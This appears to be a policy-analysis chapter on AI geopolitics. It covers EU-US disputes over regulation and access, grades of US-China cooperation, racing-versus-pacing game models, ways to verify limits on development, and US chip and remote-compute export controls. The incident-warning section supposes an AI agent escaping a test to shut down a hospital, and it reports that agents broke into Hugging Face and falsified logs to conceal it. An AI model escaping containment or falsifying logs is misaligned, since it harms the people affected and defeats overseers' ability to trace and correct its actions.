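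### The quarrel over rules

The transatlantic argument about access grew out of an older one about regulation. At the Paris AI summit on 11 February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry". He criticised European laws on online content and privacy, and said the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. France could not persuade the United States to sign the summit's joint declaration (CP24, 2026), and Britain did not sign it either.

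Ten days after the speech, Trump backed these complaints with a memorandum that threatened tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes, fines and rules that burden American companies. In August 2025 he threatened countries that kept such taxes and rules with tariffs and restrictions on American chip exports. That December the Commission fined Elon Musk's social network X €120 million for breaking the EU's law on online platforms. The State Department then barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner most closely associated with that law, and four other Europeans from entering the United States.

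American officials have a point that the EU's digital competition law falls mainly on American companies. Five of the seven companies that the EU has designated as "gatekeepers" under the law are American, though this is partly because those five dominate the market. The other two are China's ByteDance and the Netherlands' Booking. Some Europeans share the American worry that regulation slows growth. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked Brussels to pause parts of the EU's AI Act for two years. In November the European Commission proposed postponing the act's duties for high-risk uses.

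The June order complicates the US administration's complaint that Europe stifles innovation, because it forced a model with hundreds of millions of users off the market in one evening. Anthropic says it wants governments to have the power to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Whatever the AI Act's faults, companies can read it before they release a model. Von der Leyen still praised the United States in Evian for making AI companies act responsibly, which suggests that the two sides agree on the danger more than their quarrel implies. In May, all seven G7 governments had accepted that AI poses "certain risks" and promised an "innovation-friendly approach" to them.

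Trump's threat of August 2025 provides the best argument for sovereignty in this dispute, because the argument holds even if a total cut-off is unlikely. If European developers depend on American chips, Washington can slow deliveries whenever Brussels is about to fine an American company, and European officials may go easier on the company without being ordered to. A European fallback would weaken that pressure but not remove it, since Washington could still put tariffs on German cars.

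### What sovereignty would cost

Full ownership is out of reach for the foreseeable future. Even the American technology giants, which have the biggest budgets in the industry, depend on foreign suppliers.

A fallback costs far less. Alibaba has stayed within months of the American frontier, and matching the annual spending in its original investment plan would take about 0.1% of the EU's annual output. Mistral, the best-known European developer of language models, raised roughly $2 billion in a single round in September 2025, most of it from ASML. The Chinese developer Z.ai had raised about as much in total by spring 2026. Lack of money alone can't explain why the leading open-weight models are Chinese and not French.

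Talent is part of the explanation. The French council says France struggles to keep its own talent because, apart from Mistral, AMI Labs and a few other exceptions, it offers developers very few chances to work at the frontier. The council hoped the June order would help, because thousands of foreign engineers in America had just seen how quickly their own employers could lock them out. It also wants part of Europe's public computing power, including the supercomputers Jupiter in Germany and Alice Recoque in France, to be reserved for frontier research.

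Critics of sovereignty can point out that both of those machines use American-designed processors, Nvidia's in Jupiter and AMD's in Alice Recoque. The gigafactories will probably need Nvidia chips too, so Europe would be escaping one dependence on the United States by deepening another. This objection rules out calling the result full ownership, but it is weaker against a fallback, because a delivered chip keeps working after its maker stops selling. If Washington blocked the next order, Europe would still have a few years to react before its machines became outdated, whereas Anthropic's customers had no time to react on 12 June.

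The harder objection is that a European company that has to use a weaker model gets less done, and that a policy that slowed adoption would harm Europe more than an occasional interruption. Europe can have a fallback without requiring everyone to use it, just as a hospital can keep a generator and still buy electricity from the grid. But unlike a generator, a model developer can't sit idle for years, because without customers it goes bankrupt or falls behind. Somebody has to pay for it in normal times, which is the best reason for the council's proposal that public bodies buy European. Limiting the preference to services where an interruption would be dangerous would avoid most of the cost.

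The council also sees the order as a possible turning point, after which AI would change from a cheap commodity into a scarce resource that a few actors control. The return of Fable 5 and the steady supply of Chinese open weights are evidence against this for ordinary uses, but it is more plausible for models like Mythos. A fallback model several months behind can draft contracts well, but a bank needs to find the flaws in its software before an attacker with a newer model does.

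The council distrusts warnings about catastrophic risk, which it attributes to big technology companies' strategy of keeping advanced models to themselves. Some companies do benefit from such warnings, but that doesn't make the warnings false, and Geoffrey Hinton, whom the council mentions, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely. If Europe built its own Mythos, that model would be dangerous too. Brussels might understand Washington's position better once it had to decide whether Brazilians or Indians could use the model.

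### Align, hedge or pool

Canada, Japan, Britain and other middle powers face the same choice as the EU, with fewer resources. Aligning means relying on the United States and trying to be its most useful partner. Britain comes closest, with an AI Security Institute that American laboratories value. The institute gave the British government early knowledge of new models, but this will continue only as long as the laboratories are allowed to share them.

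Hedging means using American AI while preparing alternatives. Carney said the June order showed a need to "build out and diversify", and that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI", according to ABC News' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026). Earlier that month, Canada had announced a plan to help middle powers and like-minded countries develop an alternative to the big AI companies. Two weeks later, it hedged by also backing the US-led coalition that Amodei and Hassabis proposed. The risk is that Washington punishes countries for hedging. Canada had less goodwill to lose than most because it pulled out of trade talks with the United States in August.

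Japan hedges through international institutions. In 2023 it launched the Hiroshima AI Process, under which developers voluntarily report how they manage risks. Thirty-one organisations now do so, up from 19 in the first round, and 69 countries and the EU belong to the process's group of supporters. 春夏冬 argues that Japan gains when the G7 builds on existing work, because Japan already runs this framework. But all twelve new organisations are foreign, and influence over reporting does not guarantee continued access to AI models.

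Pooling resources is the most ambitious option for countries that cannot afford a fallback alone. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, told the Evian meeting that the G7 should make "the second most capable AI" as well as the best. He has a commercial interest, since Cohere sells AI that might fill that place, but the idea is sound in principle. Training is the part countries can share, because they pay for it once and can copy the resulting model.

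If one member controlled a shared model, the June problem would return. France could cut off Canada's access as easily as Washington did. The partners could avoid this by giving each member a full copy of the weights and requiring each to own enough chips to run the model. Fighter aircraft could never be shared this way. But more copies would make theft easier, and each government would have to trust the others' security. That might be too much to ask for a model like Mythos, so pooling is more promising for the ordinary models used in offices and public services.

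## Competitive and cooperative stances between rivals

The United States and China expect to remain rivals, unlike Canada and Japan, which can argue with Washington about access to AI because they expect to remain its friends. But the two rivals also cooperate, sometimes in the same week that they compete. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. On 19 November Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, and American officials announced that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

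A government takes a competitive stance when it judges a policy mainly by whether the policy improves its position relative to a rival, and a cooperative stance when it looks mainly at joint gains or shared risks. The same government can take both stances, because some policies affect who is ahead and others affect dangers that both sides face.

The Biden administration deliberately restricted chip exports to China while reopening military and diplomatic channels with Beijing. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that the administration saw dialogue as a way to reduce misperception rather than as a concession. In spring 2023 the two governments had practically no active channel apart from meetings of their most senior officials, according to Pacific Forum (2024). By late 2024 they had more than 20. The Trump administration has described its approach in similar terms. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's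 top policy official, said in December 2026 that the United States was not "pursuing the strangulation of China" but did insist on a favourable balance of power in the region, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

### Five grades of cooperation

Rivals can cooperate a little or a lot. The table runs roughly from the cheapest form to the most expensive.

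| Grade | What the rivals do | What it costs each side | United States and China, early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Talking | compare their views of the risks | officials' time | agreed |
| Warning of incidents | tell each other when an AI system does something dangerous | admitting failures | agreed, details missing |
| Shared testing practice | exchange methods for evaluating models | revealing some of what their testers know | proposed by Washington |
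| Limits on particular uses | promise not to use AI for certain purposes | a military option | spoken or brief understandings |
| Verified limits on development | slow or cap frontier training and let others check | a possible lead, and secrecy | refused by both |

Talks between rival governments produce few measurable results, but they let each side learn what the other fears. Sam Bresnick of CSET told VOA that the "low-hanging fruit" was a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home.

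Incident warnings matter because a victim may not be able to tell an accident from an attack. If an American AI agent escaped from a test and shut down a hospital in Chengdu, Chinese investigators would trace the intrusion to American servers and might reasonably conclude that the United States had attacked. A quick call could prevent retaliation. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, so in a similar case even the developer might need time to work out what happened.

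Technology policy analyst Paul Triolo told VOA that a warning system would first require each government to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and they would probably need technical staff to run the channel. Triolo thinks the channel's durability would depend on how well it protected sensitive information, since a warning also reveals to a rival what the sender's models can do. A government could also launch a deliberate attack and use the channel to call it an accident.

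Nearly every school accepts the first two grades. People who measure leadership by market share can share testing methods without losing sales, and customers may trust well-tested products more. A cap on development, however, would leave them with less to sell. Those who think power comes from adoption would lose less from a cap, though most of them see less need for one. Aschenbrenner expects a treaty between evenly matched rivals to fail, so he wants limits on proliferation only once an American win is certain. Amodei accepts verified limits in principle but wants democracies to keep their lead. Tegmark cares most about stopping uncontrollable AI and would start with national safety standards, which a country can adopt without trusting other countries. Deterrence by sabotage doesn't fit the scale because it needs no agreement.

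Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up.

### A game of racing and pacing

A simple two-player game shows why reasonable people disagree about the fifth grade. Each side chooses either to race or to pace, which means deliberately slowing its frontier development. The numbers are invented, so only the pattern matters.

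- A side that gets the lead alone wins 10, and the side left behind gets 0.
- If both race, they stay level and get 5 each.
- If both pace, they get 6 each, because they avoid some of the waste of racing.
- The chance of a disaster that hits both sides is 20% if both race, 10% if one does and 0 if neither does.
- A disaster destroys the prizes and costs each side a further amount, D.

A side's expected payoff is the prize times the chance of no disaster, minus D times the chance of disaster. If both race and D is 10, each gets 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 2. The same formula gives the other payoffs.

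| What happens | Formula | D = 10 | D = 35 | D = 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| You race, rival races | 4 − 0.2D | 2 | −3 | −6 |
| You race, rival paces | 9 − 0.1D | 8 | 5.5 | 4 |
| You pace, rival races | −0.1D | −1 | −3.5 | −5 |
| You pace, rival paces | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

When D is 10, racing is better whatever the rival does. It gives you 2 instead of −1 if the rival races, and 8 instead of 6 if the rival paces. Both sides therefore race and get 2 each, although they would have got 6 each if both had paced. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to pace doesn't solve it because each side gains by breaking it.

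When D is 35, each side's best choice is to match its rival. If the rival paces, pacing is better (6 versus 5.5), and if the rival races, racing is better (−3 versus −3.5). Both pacing and both racing are stable, since neither side gains by changing its choice alone. Which one they end up with depends on trust. With these numbers, a side should pace if it thinks the rival is more than 50% likely to do the same.

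When D is 50, pacing is better even against a rival that races. You get −5 instead of −6, because the danger added by your own racing outweighs its benefit. The dilemma ends once D passes 30, and once D passes 40, pacing is better whether or not you trust your rival to pace.

Much of the disagreement over pacing is about how likely a disaster is and how much a lead is worth, as well as how bad a disaster would be. If D is 50 but disaster is half as likely, racing alone has a payoff of 7, and racing against a racer has a payoff of −0.5 instead of −2.5, so the prisoner's dilemma returns. If D is 35 and the value of a sole lead rises from 10 to 11, racing against a rival that paces has a payoff of 6.4, and pacing together is no longer stable. Someone who thinks rivals will copy any breakthrough within months might value a sole lead at only 7. For that person, pacing together is stable even when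 D is 10, because racing alone has a payoff of 5.3. Aschenbrenner and Tegmark can therefore both reason correctly and reach opposite conclusions, because they start from different estimates of the prize and the danger.

The two governments may also disagree about D. If one puts it at 50 and the other at 10, the more worried government paces and gets −5, while the other races and gets 8. A government that fears AI therefore has a reason to hide its fear.

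A purely competitive stance changes the game the most. If a government cares only about the difference between its payoff and its rival's, D cancels out because the disaster hurts both equally. Racing against a rival that paces puts the government 9 ahead, and pacing against a rival that races puts it 9 behind, so it would race at any level of danger.

### "Racing to the Precipice"

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a better-known model in which caution is a matter of degree. It works as follows:

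1. Each team gets a level of capability at random, between 0 and some maximum.
2. Each team chooses how much safety to apply, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, so caution slows it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI.
4. The chance of avoiding disaster equals the winner's safety level.
5. A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, it gets 1 minus its "enmity" towards the rival.

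A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level equal to the maximum capability divided by the product of the number of teams and their enmity, capped at 1. With two teams, full enmity and a maximum capability of 1, the safety level is 1 ÷ (2 × 1) = 0.5, so there is a 50% chance of disaster. Four teams would choose 0.25, raising the chance of disaster to 75%. Halving the enmity between two teams would make them choose complete safety. Raising the maximum capability also increases safety, because teams that can win through skill have less need to take risks.

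The surprising result concerns information. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman concluded that teams become more dangerous as they learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. Solving their model for two teams gives these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| nothing | 50% | 0% |
| its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| both teams' capabilities | 67% | 42% |

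In both columns, danger is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rival's. A team that knows nothing might be ahead, so it can be somewhat cautious, but a team that learns it is weak can win only by cutting corners on safety. Learning the rival's capability as well has a less consistent effect. At an enmity of 0.5, it reduces the danger from 56% to 42%, because a team that can see it is well ahead takes fewer risks. The general claim that information increases danger is therefore too strong even within the model, at least for two moderately hostile teams, and would be a poor reason to reject incident warnings. Both governments can also already learn from public tests roughly how far apart their models are, so they can't return to the case where neither side knows anything.

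When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, so doubling the lead improves safety as much as halving the enmity. This supports the idea of a protective lead, but a policy that lengthens the lead could also increase enmity enough to cancel the benefit. If export controls made the American lead 50% longer and the two governments 50% more hostile, the leader would be no safer.

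Later researchers have qualified the model. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *To Regulate or Not*, studied developers that copy whichever strategy is doing well. When someone can achieve supremacy soon, those who ignore safety tend to win, and regulation may be necessary. When supremacy is far off, society does better under some conditions if developers take more risks, so the same rules could do harm. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, identified five factors that make cooperation between developers more likely: trust, a shared gain from cooperating, a shared loss from failing to, little harm from cooperating when others don't, and little advantage from not cooperating when others do. Each corresponds to a number in the two-player game that someone could try to change. Cheaper access to the leader's products, for instance,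 would reduce the loss from being behind.

All of these models assume that safety work slows developers down. When customers refuse to buy unreliable agents, safety work can also help a company compete, and the pressure to neglect it is weaker than the models predict.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The first understanding about AI and weapons came when President Biden met Xi in Lima in November 2024. The White House said the two leaders "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and the Chinese account contained an equivalent line. Neither text defined control. An officer who has four minutes to approve a launch recommended by an AI system is formally in control, but the system has made most of the decision. The understanding also had no means of checking compliance and did not cover Russia.

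AI returned to the agenda when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) credits that meeting with moving AI into a "more pragmatic framework for bilateral strategic dialogue". The framework took shape during Xi's visit to Washington in September, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both governments' announcements. The White House said the two countries had "established" a Super Intelligence Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November". China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue" with the same purpose and the next exchange "in November". Both governments also announced a channel for incidents.

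The two governments' different names for the technology caused some confusion. The White House said the two sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", and Trump said Xi seemed to like the term. China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American side's phrase, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM comments on US' use of 'superintelligence' instead of 'artificial intelligence'*, and China's own documents still use "AI". The difference has no practical effect, but it shows the value of comparing both governments' accounts of an agreement.

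The United States and China disagree about the purpose of their AI dialogue. Guo Jiakun, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, called it an "important pathway" for global AI governance and wanted the United Nations to have the central role (Yeni Şafak, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). American officials want a hotline, which Chinese officials hope will grow into something larger.

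The White House also did not define what counts as an incident for the incident channel, and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) found it unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Bessent has mentioned uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups as possible subjects for the talks. In a speech on 10 November, he added exchanges of "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

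The Shenzhen understanding is the vaguest of the three. In the same interview, Bessent said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". An automatic gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship would break the first rule but probably not the second. The Chinese account is more general still. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for coordination to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but mentions no promise about military decisions. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

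The understanding may still be useful, because officials in both countries can now cite it when somebody proposes removing people from a decision. It has not stopped military work on autonomy. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command in September, according to Frudd's (2026) Epoch Times article, *Bessent*.

The latest news, from early December, concerns the armed forces more than AI. Defence officials held talks on crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and a group that works on avoiding dangerous encounters at sea and in the air met in Shanghai later that month. The Korea Times also reported slow progress on a memorandum on preventing military accidents, partly because American officials disagree among themselves. Trump and Xi were due to hold their fourth meeting of the year at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Reports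 from Shenzhen describe the leaders' conversation but give no results from the AI dialogue that was due in November.

### Proposals to pace the frontier

None of these agreements slows AI development. The advocates of pacing in 2026 included the signatories of an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" and Amodei, whose essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" proposed three steps:

1. AI companies let independent evaluators work inside them.
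2. The companies coordinate the pace of progress across the industry.
3. Governments cooperate globally, which would have to include China.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. The Indian news agency ANI reported in September that Altman had agreed with the aim and promised that OpenAI would do the same. The second step is harder because competitors that agree to slow down may break antitrust law unless a government allows it. The third step requires the fifth grade of cooperation.

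Amodei thinks the lead of American companies limits how far democracies can slow down until China joins them. If the lead were six months, American companies could stop completely for six months before Chinese ones caught up. If they worked at half speed, they would lose half a month of lead every month, so the slowdown could last a year. At 80% of normal speed, it could last two and a half years. This assumes Chinese developers would keep their current speed. They learn partly from American models, so they might slow down as well, and the lead would then last longer.

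Amodei also wants to keep the lead "as large as possible" to leave room for pacing. The people Qian asked in Washington couldn't say how large a lead would be enough, so she fears that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against slowing down. She thinks people keep finding new reasons to feel behind, such as China's engineers, electricity and data, and proposes asking whether each one could change the frontier during a slowdown. Most could not. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of China's supply. Of 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

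Qian's argument works well against people who point to China's power stations. Amodei has the better reply, because he is concerned with the lead in models, which testers can measure. But he hasn't answered her question either. If he and others who want a longer lead said how many months ahead they would need to be before they started to slow down, it would be much easier to believe that they intended to.

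Neither government has accepted the idea. Trump told Fox News that he was open to "reasonable" rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value", according to Frudd. Bessent said that the United States "must stay ahead", and his November speech described the dialogue without any commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Beijing had already responded to Amodei's essay by complaining of fear-mongering. Foreign minister Wang Yi has since proposed that the two countries discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026), but he did not mention slowing down. China doesn't want an agreement that would preserve the lead the United States wants to keep.

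In the two-player game, these refusals have two possible explanations. The governments may be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would race even if it knew the other would pace. Or both may prefer to pace together, but each doubts that the other would. The second problem is easier to solve because reassurance might be enough, while the first requires a way to catch and punish cheating. Both situations lead to racing, so we can't tell which one the governments are in by watching what they do.

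### Could anyone verify a limit?

Verification can make pacing stable even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose D is 10, the game repeats every year, and both sides go back to racing for good after either one cheats. The cheater gains 2 in the first year (8 instead of 6) but loses 4 in every later year (2 instead of 6), so a side that cares enough about later years will not cheat. The argument fails if one undetected year is enough to gain a decisive advantage, because the cheater would not have to worry about later years. People who expect an intelligence explosion therefore have reason to require much faster detection than people who expect steady progress.

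Compute is the most promising thing to monitor, because chips are physical objects that few factories can make. Wasil, Reed and colleagues examined ten methods in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024). Some, such as satellite images, energy monitoring and customs data, need no consent from the country being watched, while others, such as data centre inspections, do. The rest depend on features of the chips, which might report their location or how much computing they have done.

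*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) described how inspectors could check a training run. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were working on, and the developer would keep enough records to prove how it had produced that model. Inspectors would also track chip sales so that nobody could build a large hidden stock. A rival government could then check compliance without watching the training as it happened.

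Sceptics reasonably object that Chinese officials are unlikely to trust an American chip that reports its activity. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected security flaws in its H20 chip, although Nvidia denied that the chip had backdoors. Americans would likewise need to trust the reporting system in Huawei's chips, and a thorough inspection of either country's data centres could reveal valuable secrets. Counting chips would also become pointless if, as Rendall and colleagues fear, ordinary hardware eventually becomes enough.

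Changes in how companies train models create a more immediate difficulty. Early proposals focused on pre-training, the long first stage. Post-training, which improves the model afterwards, is easier to split into smaller jobs, and some of it resembles ordinary use. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training will grow from about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 to 55% by late 2026, while pre-training will fall from 67% to 7%. A treaty that limited only the largest pre-training runs would leave most of the work unrestricted.

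Rough limits on AI development are easier to verify than precise ones. Satellites can spot a new data centre that uses as much power as a city, so two governments could probably verify a cap on building such sites today. But they could not verify that nobody was training a stronger model at existing sites, and a real agreement to pace AI development would have to cover that training.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are cautiously optimistic about that harder task. They identify six largely independent approaches, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them and programmes for whistleblowers, so anyone trying to cheat would have to defeat several at once. But much of this technology doesn't exist yet, and nobody has tested it against a determined government. Washington and Beijing could pay for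 the research without first agreeing to slow down. Without that research, even if both governments wanted to slow down, they would have to take each other's word that they were doing so.

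## Restricting chips and computing power

Few factories can make advanced chips, which would help inspectors monitor AI development and also makes the chips easy to withhold. Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep the most advanced chips away from Chinese companies. Although it could do this without Beijing's agreement, it has needed a lot of help from the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan, and more recently from Malaysia.

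### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export controls. It lists the goods, destinations and uses for which a seller needs a licence, and rarely bans a sale outright. It also announces how strictly it will judge applications. Under a "presumption of denial" it refuses almost all of them, while under "case-by-case review" applicants have a real chance of approval. Officials can therefore reopen a market by changing the review policy, without taking any products off the list.

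The list rates AI chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is processing. Chips run faster on shorter numbers, and the multiplication roughly offsets this. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000, well above the main threshold of 4,800. Some slower chips also need a licence if they pack enough performance into a small area, because a buyer could combine many of them.

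Most of these chips come from factories in Taiwan, so controls on goods leaving American ports would achieve little. Under its "foreign direct product" rules, BIS claims authority over a foreign-made item if it was made with certain American technology, software or machinery, as practically every advanced chip is. The claim also covers chips that a foreign company has built into a server (National Law Review, 2026). The first Trump administration used such a rule to cut Huawei off from TSMC.

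Separate controls cover the machines that make chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security has said the two sets of controls together aim to restrict China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make its own. A ban on chips hurts the buyer once existing stocks run short, while a ban on machines affects how many years the buyer needs to produce a substitute. The machine controls depend on allies because the Dutch and Japanese governments license their own companies' exports.

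### Chips designed to fit the rules

The October 2022 rule applied to chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia legally sold China the H800, a version of the H100 with the same speed but slower connections. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. BIS closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping connection speed from the test.

Nvidia then designed the H20. Its TPP is about 2,400, roughly 15% of the H100's, but it moves data in and out of memory faster. Memory speed often matters more than processing speed when a model is answering questions, so the H20 was poor for training but good for everyday use. In December 2024 BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory as well. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* gives the aims of that round as delaying China's development of advanced AI and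 impairing its domestic chip industry. These aims were much broader than in 2022, when officials had talked mainly about military uses.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 extended chip export licensing to the whole world. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes its tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy chips with few restrictions, while arms-embargoed countries such as China remained shut out. Other countries got national allowances, for most of them around 50,000 H100s over about three years. Poland and Switzerland were below the top tier. The rule also put the first export controls on the weights of advanced closed models. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

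### The H20 and the H200

The Trump administration has changed its policy on selling AI chips to China several times. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export its H20 chip there, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion. In July the administration let sales resume, and Nvidia later agreed to give the US government 15% of the revenue from them. By then Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying the chip.

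In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, in return for a quarter of the revenue. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, more than six times that of the H20. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) formally moved certain chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

Trump's policy resembles the one Sullivan rejected in 2022, when he said that staying "a couple of generations ahead" was no longer enough. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's newest chips. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that in November 2026 Trump suggested the United States could sell China the next generation, Blackwell, in two or three years, once it is no longer the most advanced. Under this approach, Chinese companies keep improving but always use older hardware.

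Reuters reported at the end of 2025 that Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million Nvidia H200 chips for 2026. Few arrived, partly because Beijing held up purchases. Mathur (2026) reported in *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter that ended in October 2026, then stopped shipping them without saying why.

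### Rented computing power: the November 2026 rule

A Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced chip could still rent remote access to one in Malaysia. BIS had long advised that providing computing power was a service, which its rules on goods did not cover. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend the controls to remote access, but the Senate did not pass it.

A scandal led to curbs on China's remote access to American AI chips before the Senate acted. In November Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a woman who had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore firm. Officials in Washington think Megaspeed may have diverted Nvidia chips to China, as Stan (2026) reported in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. Huang returned after 11 days. While he was away, the Bureau of Industry and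 Security (BIS) issued a rule on remote access that took effect on 19 November. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Commerce and the Treasury had been quarrelling over Megaspeed, and Trump suggested that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have held back to protect relations with China.

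Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that it knows will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP (total processing performance) to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) counts 22 embargoed countries, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. The threshold equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, which have a TPP of about 16,000 each. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the figure for newer chips at about 330.

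DeepSeek said the final training run for its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. Running day and night, 750 such chips could repeat that run in about five months, so a Chinese start-up could still rent enough chips to do it without anyone needing a licence. But V3 came out in December 2024, and a company trying to match the best models of late 2026 would need far more computing power.

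Several provisions make the limit hard to avoid:

- Chips in separate data centres count together if the sites work as a single system.
- A company based in Singapore counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is Chinese.
- A non-Chinese customer counts if it uses the chips to train or provide models for a Chinese company.
- If a data centre won't say enough about its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use.
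- Chips that are already installed can need a licence if their owner starts renting them to Chinese companies.

Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the limit got 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The main exception is for systems that only recommend products or content, such as those used by online shops and social networks.

A Chinese company can presumably still rent 700 chips at each of ten unconnected sites. These would be of little use for one large training run, in which the chips have to exchange data constantly, but could work well for answering customers' questions. The rule applies to exports and transfers abroad, so it does not appear to stop a Chinese company from renting chips inside the United States.

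In the same rule, BIS added five countries to the roughly 40 for which exporters already needed a licence to ship advanced chips, whoever the buyer was, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

| Where the chips are going | Does the supplier need a licence? |
| --- | --- |
| A company based in China, Macau or an embargoed country, or its subsidiary anywhere | Yes, as before |
| A foreign data centre that rents more than 12 million TPP to such companies | Yes, since November 2026 |
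| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Yes, since November 2026, unless the recipient belongs to an American company and the supplier reports the sale |
| The United Arab Emirates | Yes, unless only preapproved companies take part |
| A French data centre with no such customers | No, but the supplier has to check who the customers are |

The row on the UAE follows Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). American companies are exempt only from the licence requirement for the five countries. If Microsoft rented out too many chips in Jakarta to a Chinese customer, it would still need a licence.

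The rule also formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule, including its tiers and its control on model weights. But the new rule is stricter in at least one respect. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Diffusion Rule would have let exporters ship more than twice the new threshold without a licence. The law firm also doubts that BIS has the authority for the whole rule, because the bureau had supported the bill to extend its powers. A company that lost Chinese customers could make that argument in court.

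### The case for restriction

Supporters of these controls come from both American parties. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, wants to send China neither chips nor the equipment to make them. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, said the November rule closed "dangerous export control loopholes". Their case has four premises:

1. A shortage of compute limits what Chinese AI developers can do.
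2. China cannot soon replace the chips and machines it is missing.
3. The United States and its allies can enforce the controls.
4. The delay to China is worth what it costs.

Someone could accept the first three points and still oppose the controls, because Nvidia's lost sales or a cut-off of Chinese minerals might do more harm than the delay does good.
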